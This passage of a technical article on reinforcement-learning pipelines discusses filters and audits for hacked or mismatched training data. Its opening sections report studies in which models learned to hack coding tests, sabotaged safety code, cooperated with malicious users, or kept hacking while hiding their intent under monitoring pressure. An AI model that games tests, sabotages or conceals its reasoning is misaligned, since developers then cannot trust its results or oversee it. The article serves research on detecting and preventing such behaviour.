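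A developer may worry mainly about what else a model learns from hacking tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated settings. Some cooperated with malicious users or sabotaged safety-related code. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in that study: preventing the hacking, training on more diverse safety data with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. Wong and colleagues add that a penalty based on perfect labels was one effective way to prevent hacking.

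In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains this as another way of re-contextualizing data. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the training prompt was more innocent than the one that produced the solutions, so hack-related reasoning became part of the model's ordinary behavior. An inoculation prompt instead ties the hacks to a special instruction that is later removed.

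*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) calls inoculation prompting the most reliable of Anthropic's remedies and reproduces its benefit with Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned. Models trained with the prompt still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. A filter that tested each episode for hacks would have rejected most of the data from the later part of that training.

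Other replication attempts have had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models that hacked consistently but did not consistently become misaligned. A prompt that asked for hacks led to the highest average misalignment, although they caution that the rates were low and the error bars wide. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on hacks both scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

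Inoculation prompting is also less reliable at reducing the hacking itself. Wong and colleagues found that the trained model rarely hacked in some runs and almost always hacked in others. In the puzzle experiments, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking but slowed progress on the real task.

A model's stated view of hacking is a poor predictor of how it will generalize. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then described hacking favorably, even under adversarial questioning. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents.

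### A wrong label and a right label of the wrong thing

A hack filter can fail in two ways, and better labels fix only one of them. The simpler failure is that the classifier misses hacks. If 20 of 100 episodes are hacks and the classifier catches 90% of them with no false alarms, two hacks remain among the 82 episodes kept. That is 2.4%, twice the share that was enough to start Qwen2.5-7B hacking on the arithmetic puzzles.

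Missed hacks can also defeat a penalty. In Wong and colleagues' environment, correct formatting earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3. If the trainer penalizes 90% of hacks, a hack's average reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking still earns more on average than an ordinary wrong answer, which earns 0.5. The penalty equals the 3 points for passing, but with labels that are 90% accurate, it would have to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33, to remove that advantage. One of the three penalized runs with these labels learned to hack.

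Overall accuracy is not the best guide to whether a classifier will work, though. A language-model judge in the same study was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks. It still gave some protection when used as a penalty but failed in two of three runs when used as a screen, and both uses hurt programming performance. A classifier's accuracy can also change during training. It fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end in the runs where hacking took hold.

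A filter can have the other fault even when every label is right. In the notation for mismatches, if the intended signal s is whether an episode contains a hack, then K(m) and K(s) were identical in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, and the filter worked exactly as designed. But its designers cared about whether training on an episode would make the model hack more, and the filter was badly mismatched with that signal.

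A label based on the solution alone could not have captured that signal, because the effect of training on a solution also depended on the prompt and the model. The same solutions reduced hacking with one training prompt and increased it with another. With the prompt held fixed, they increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1.

A developer could also filter the reasoning. One of the researchers on the GPT-4o-mini study guessed that halving the number of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in that model and by 70% in the others, but gave no results. Optimizing against suspicious reasoning also carries a risk. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that a model under strong optimization pressure kept hacking but hid its intent. A more direct approach is to examine how the data would change the model. Hadley and Gultepe found that the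 gradients from a biased teacher's data correlated with the vector they had used to create the bias. An audit of this kind might detect a trait that no reader could find in the text, but the auditor has to know which trait to look for.

The source of the data may explain why filtering worked for the puzzles and failed for GPT-4o-mini. Nobody told o4-mini to cheat, so removing its occasional hacks left solutions from a model that usually attempted to solve the puzzle. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, all 146 clean programs came from a model told to pass the tests by any means, and filtering the finished programs could not remove the influence of those instructions.

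## How to find a mismatch in a pipeline

A filter can test the wrong signal without causing an error, so developers have to look for the fault. They can do much of this before training by reading the code and running a few made-up examples through it.

### From the filter's purpose to a test

The check has five steps:

1. State the filter's purpose in one sentence. "Keep groups that contain both right and wrong answers" is precise enough. "Keep informative groups" isn't, because two people could disagree about whether a given group belongs in the batch.
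2. Find the line of code that computes the metric. The name of a field or setting isn't enough.
3. List everything the code adds to that number, scales it by, clips from it or substitutes for it before the filter runs.
4. For each item on the list, work out an input that would make the metric disagree with the outcome.
5. Build that input and run it through the pipeline.

These steps are engineering judgment, and no experiment has compared them with another procedure.

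The list in step 3 can be long. NeMo RL can rescale rewards and penalize length, according to NVIDIA's code reference. When used with NeMo-Gym, it can also set a reward to zero for duplicated reasoning, an empty final answer, unwanted tokens or a malformed tag around the reasoning. These four penalties are off by default. If a developer turns on the malformed-tag penalty, a group of eight right answers, one with a malformed tag, could get seven 1s and a 0, the same rewards as a group with one wrong answer. The group with eight right answers is a good test input for step 5.

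Some code selects data even though nobody thinks of it as a filter. When NeMo RL generates and trains at the same time, it can save finished groups in a checkpoint and reuse them after a restart. A group is finished only when its longest rollout is, so the first few steps after the restart favor prompts with short answers. NVIDIA documents this bias and lets users discard the saved groups.

Missing values can have a similar effect. AgentScope's library includes a filter that removes any sample whose reward is missing or not a number. If a checker crashes mostly on complicated expressions, that filter will skew the data toward problems with simple answers, although its stated purpose is only to remove invalid data.

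### An audit of 1,000 groups

Suppose the purpose is to keep mixed groups, but the filter tests for spread in a total reward that includes a length penalty. The developer records the verifier's marks for 1,000 groups and whether the filter kept each group:

| Verifier's marks | Kept | Dropped | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some right, some wrong | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| All right | 200 | 50 | 250 |
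| All wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The filter kept every mixed group but removed only 80 of the 400 unanimous groups, which raised the share of mixed groups from 60% to 65%. Of the 920 groups it kept, 320 (35%) have no contrast in outcome.

You wouldn't see this in the reward curve. If half the answers in the mixed groups are right, 54.3% of the answers in the kept groups are right, compared with 55% before filtering. A later batch might contain 400 mixed groups, 350 all right and 250 all wrong. If the filter again keeps four-fifths of the unanimous groups, 54.5% of the answers in the kept groups are right, so the curve stays flat. But unanimous groups, which have no contrast in outcome, now make up 55% of the kept groups, up from 35%.

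A trainer that stores the verifier's marks can produce this table at every step with very little extra computation. But the table only compares the filter's metric with those marks, so it can't show whether the marks are wrong. Someone has to check a sample of them by hand or with a better verifier.

### How many items to check

If a fraction f of the kept items is faulty, a random sample of n items contains at least one fault with probability

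1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 0.05 and n = 59, the chance of finding at least one fault is just over 95%. A developer who checks 59 random items and finds no fault can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%.

A lower rate can still matter, as the 1.2% hack rate in the arithmetic-puzzle data did. At that rate, a sample of 59 items would contain no hacks almost half the time, and a reviewer would need 249 items to have a 95% chance of finding one. These sample sizes are large enough only if the reviewer recognizes every fault. A reviewer who misses half of them would need 119 items instead of 59.

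The items should come from different prompts. With Xin's correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group, 56 rollouts from seven groups would give only about as much information as 12 independent ones. Checking one rollout from each of 59 groups gives much more information for slightly more work.

Some published evidence suggests that auditing before training helps. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study of programming problems with weak tests, in which checking 16 samples per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the rewards for wrong code.

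### Why discarded items need their own audit

A sample of kept items can't show which useful items the filter dropped. Suppose a strict filter keeps 100 of 1,000 groups, all of them useful, and 5% of the 900 it discards are useful too. A sample of the kept groups would contain no errors, but the filter has discarded 45 of the 145 useful groups, or 31%.

The two samples should be drawn separately, because a sample of 59 from the whole set in the 1,000-group audit would contain about five discarded groups, too few to learn much. The trainer also has to save the discarded data, or at least the prompt, metric and marks, and many pipelines delete it. Elsewhere in NeMo RL, a step that drops sequences with inconsistent probabilities returns a statistic called `masked_correct_pct`, presumably the percentage of dropped sequences that were correct. A similar statistic would be useful for any filter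 on single rollouts.

Dropping data can also bias training even when each decision looks reasonable. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* that selective use of data changes the distribution the model learns from, and they correct for this with importance sampling. If a filter keeps an item with probability q, the trainer multiplies the kept item's contribution by 1/q, so its expected contribution stays the same (q · 1/q = 1). This works only when q is above zero. The filter that dropped every right answer longer than 341 characters had q = 0 for those answers, so no weight could restore them.

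The same filter can bias training more in one project than in another. The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that the size of the bias from excluding overlong responses depends on the dataset and the model's current response lengths, among other things. The post is an opinion based on other people's plots, but it is a good reason to repeat an audit after changing the data or the model.

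### Changes that should make no difference

An accuracy filter should keep the same groups whatever the weight of the length penalty. To test this, a developer can save a batch of rollouts, recompute the rewards with several weights and compare which groups the filter keeps. The rollouts have to stay the same, because a model trained with a different penalty would write different answers.

One of the penalty weights tested has to be zero. A zero-variance filter on total reward counts any difference as spread, so it keeps a unanimous group with varied lengths whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.03. A developer who only reduced the weight would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the penalty doesn't affect the filter. With the weight at zero, the filter in the audit would keep 600 groups instead of 920.

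Three other changes should leave an accuracy filter's choices alone:

- scoring wrong answers as −1 instead of 0
- adding the same format bonus to every answer
- shuffling the answers within a group

The first two tests catch the scale errors that turn a filter for mixed groups into a filter for easy prompts. None of the tests requires a person to judge an answer.

Some quantities should have a known value before training begins. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* (2026), a guide to training diffusion models, describes one example. The trainer computes the ratio of each sample's probability under the current model to its probability when the model generated it. Before the first update, this ratio should be 1 because no weight has changed. In one case it was about 0.99996 because the code had rounded stored intermediate results to a lower precision. Fixing the rounding brought the ratio to 1 in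 the standard setup. A small discrepancy remained when generation and training used different software, so a test like this needs a tolerance.

### Invented groups at the boundaries

Ordinary batches may not contain the cases that expose a fault, especially early in training. A developer can write them by hand:

| Group of eight | Accuracy filter should | Another result suggests that |
| --- | --- | --- |
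| All right, one overlong | Drop it | The metric includes a length penalty |
| All wrong, one in the required format | Drop it | The metric includes a format bonus |
| One right and seven wrong, or the reverse | Keep it | The range is too narrow or on the wrong scale |
| Long right answers and short wrong ones with equal total rewards | Keep it | The filter tests the total |
| All wrong, each with a reward of 0.1 | Drop it | The filter tests a range of rewards, or rounding creates false spread |
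| Seven marks and one missing | Stop with an error | The code fills in or ignores missing marks |

The test should start with the answer text, so that the real verifier and penalty code compute the metric. If the developer instead gives the filter function made-up accuracy values, the test will pass even if the pipeline gives that function total rewards.

These tests use little compute, so they can run every time training starts. They are based on engineering judgment and find only the faults that someone anticipated, so the random audits are needed to look for others.

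### A random filter and a separate measure of success

A filter can improve a run for reasons unrelated to its metric, such as drawing on more prompts. The right control is a filter that randomly keeps the same share of groups. Singh and colleagues used random selection this way in their published matched-compute study.

The comparison in the 1,000-group audit needs no training. A random filter that kept 92% of groups would leave the share of mixed groups at about 60%. The total-reward filter raised it to only 65%, while an accuracy filter would raise it to 100%.

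Training runs show whether the difference matters. The runs should differ in only one setting, as verl's developers recommend for any change to their recipe. Yu's two runs, which differ only in the filter's metric, are the most direct example.

verl-omni describes a similar pair for a fault in the rewards. The trainer had added random noise at different stages of generation for different rollouts of the same prompt, so two rollouts could behave identically but get different scores. This made the spread of rewards about four times as large. With the fault, the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.62 and the run lasted only 28 steps. With the noise at the same stages for all rollouts on a processor, the score rose from 0.82 to above 0.85, and the run continued past 181 steps. A zero-variance filter would not have helped, since it would have treated the false differences as useful contrast.

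Both runs also need a measure of success that neither the reward nor the filter uses. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20. In another, the reward was agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in roughly 260 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure of the outcome alongside the training reward throughout a run.

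Average accuracy can still hide losses on individual problems. In a third cited experiment, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Checking each problem separately would catch this, and may be especially important when a filter removes particular kinds of problem.

### Logs computed after filtering

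If a trainer computes its average reward after filtering, the log covers only the data that passed. An accuracy filter keeps only groups that mix right and wrong answers, so the logged average overstates a weak model's accuracy and understates a strong model's. For example, groups of eight that pass the filter average 15% right answers for a model that solves every prompt 5% of the time, and 85% for one that solves every prompt 95% of the time.

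The August 2025 proposal to add dynamic sampling to verl's main trainer describes the second of these errors. The filter may discard groups with high rewards, so the logged reward looks too low. The proposal suggests logging statistics for the whole batch before and after filtering.

NVIDIA's guide tells users of dynamic sampling to monitor `filtered_reward`, the average reward of the groups that passed the filter. The name makes the selection clear, but the metric doesn't measure how well the model does on ordinary prompts. `dynamic_sampling_num_discarded_valid_samples`, another logged metric, has a name that is easier to misread. It counts only samples that passed the filter but didn't fit in the batch, so it can be zero while the filter rejects most of what the model generates.

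Filtered averages are particularly misleading when two runs use different filters. Suppose a model produces 400 mixed groups, 550 all-right groups and 50 all-wrong groups, and half the answers in the mixed groups are right. Its true accuracy is 75%, but the logged accuracy is 50% with an accuracy filter and 73% with the total-reward filter from the audit. The mismatched filter makes the model look far better, even though the answers are the same.

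The total-reward filter also fills batches faster. At the audit's rates, collecting 1,000 groups takes about 1,090 generated groups with this filter and about 1,670 with the accuracy filter.

### Why rising accuracy is weak evidence

Even accuracy on a separate benchmark can rise when the training signal is bad. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points when trained with random rewards. According to Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who quote an earlier version of the paper, rewarding incorrect answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 24.6 points. Accuracy can therefore also rise under a mismatched filter.

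*Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO strengthens habits the model already has. Its clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow in proportion to its old value, so a common token can gain more probability than a rare one. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code without running it, and spurious rewards increased the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%. OLMo 2 and Llama models often didn't improve.

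Later studies disagree about the cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any problems this way. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains from spurious rewards to stored answers.

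Part of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template made the Qwen model much less accurate before training, and that training mostly brought it back to the level it reached without the template. Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most underreported the starting model's accuracy. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

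Memorization and low baselines don't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that clipping makes a model's output more predictable but doesn't give it a useful learning signal. They also argue that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

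The newest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) by Mao, Yu and colleagues, used synthetic arithmetic problems, which makes memorized answers an unlikely cause. The study compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of a second stage with more task-focused data. Both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain that difference, because random rewards had reinforced the same wrong answers in both.

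Mao and colleagues also trained a later checkpoint on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. Its accuracy started at 20.5%. It rose to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% with random tokens alone. They conclude that the result depends on what the starting model can almost do already and on the cues in the prompt.

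Their results also varied widely between runs. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The disagreement with Wu and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks, since both found random rewards unreliable on new problems. A developer who ran only one seed could still, by luck, get a large gain from a signal that contains no information.

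Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, but the practical advice is the same whatever the cause. Before treating higher accuracy as evidence for a filter, a team should train the same starting model with random rewards, using several seeds. It should evaluate the starting model properly and test on problems newer than the model. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using at least two model families and adding a baseline that rewards only format.

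### Separate fields and early errors

The simplest way to design against a mismatch is to store the verifier's mark and the training reward in separate fields and specify which one the filter uses. OpenRLHF's two reward fields and verl's `metric` setting make this possible. The field names should describe the contents, such as `verifier_mark` and `reward_after_penalties`, because "score" means different things in different libraries.

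Storing accuracy and total reward in separate fields doesn't prevent a mismatch if the code silently substitutes one for the other. For example, a filter might use accuracy when it is available and total reward otherwise. If a new dataset lacks the accuracy field, the filter switches to total reward even though the configuration hasn't changed. Stopping with an error would force a restart, but that usually wastes less time than a run with a mismatched filter.

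NeMo RL's length-penalty check works this way, stopping the run if the chosen setup would ignore the penalty. Another check covers two settings that are reasonable separately. One saves time by not calculating some token probabilities and passing zeros instead. The other subtracts a penalty, calculated from those probabilities, from the reward. Together they would corrupt the advantages, so the trainer rejects the combination unless the penalty's weight is zero. NVIDIA's reference gives the reason for each check but no measurement of how many bad runs they prevent, so the case for them again rests on engineering judgment.

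A filter needs a rule for missing reward values. A bug report about verl, copied on Good First Issue, describes what happens when only some samples have a particular reward field. One part of the code fills the gaps with empty values, and another part then can't average them. This fault occurs during validation and doesn't involve a filter. Replacing the empty values with zeros would avoid the error, but in a filter it would mark every unchecked answer as wrong, so a group of eight right answers with one missing reward would look mixed. A safer repair is to leave incomplete groups out, count them, and stop the run if the count rises above a small limit.
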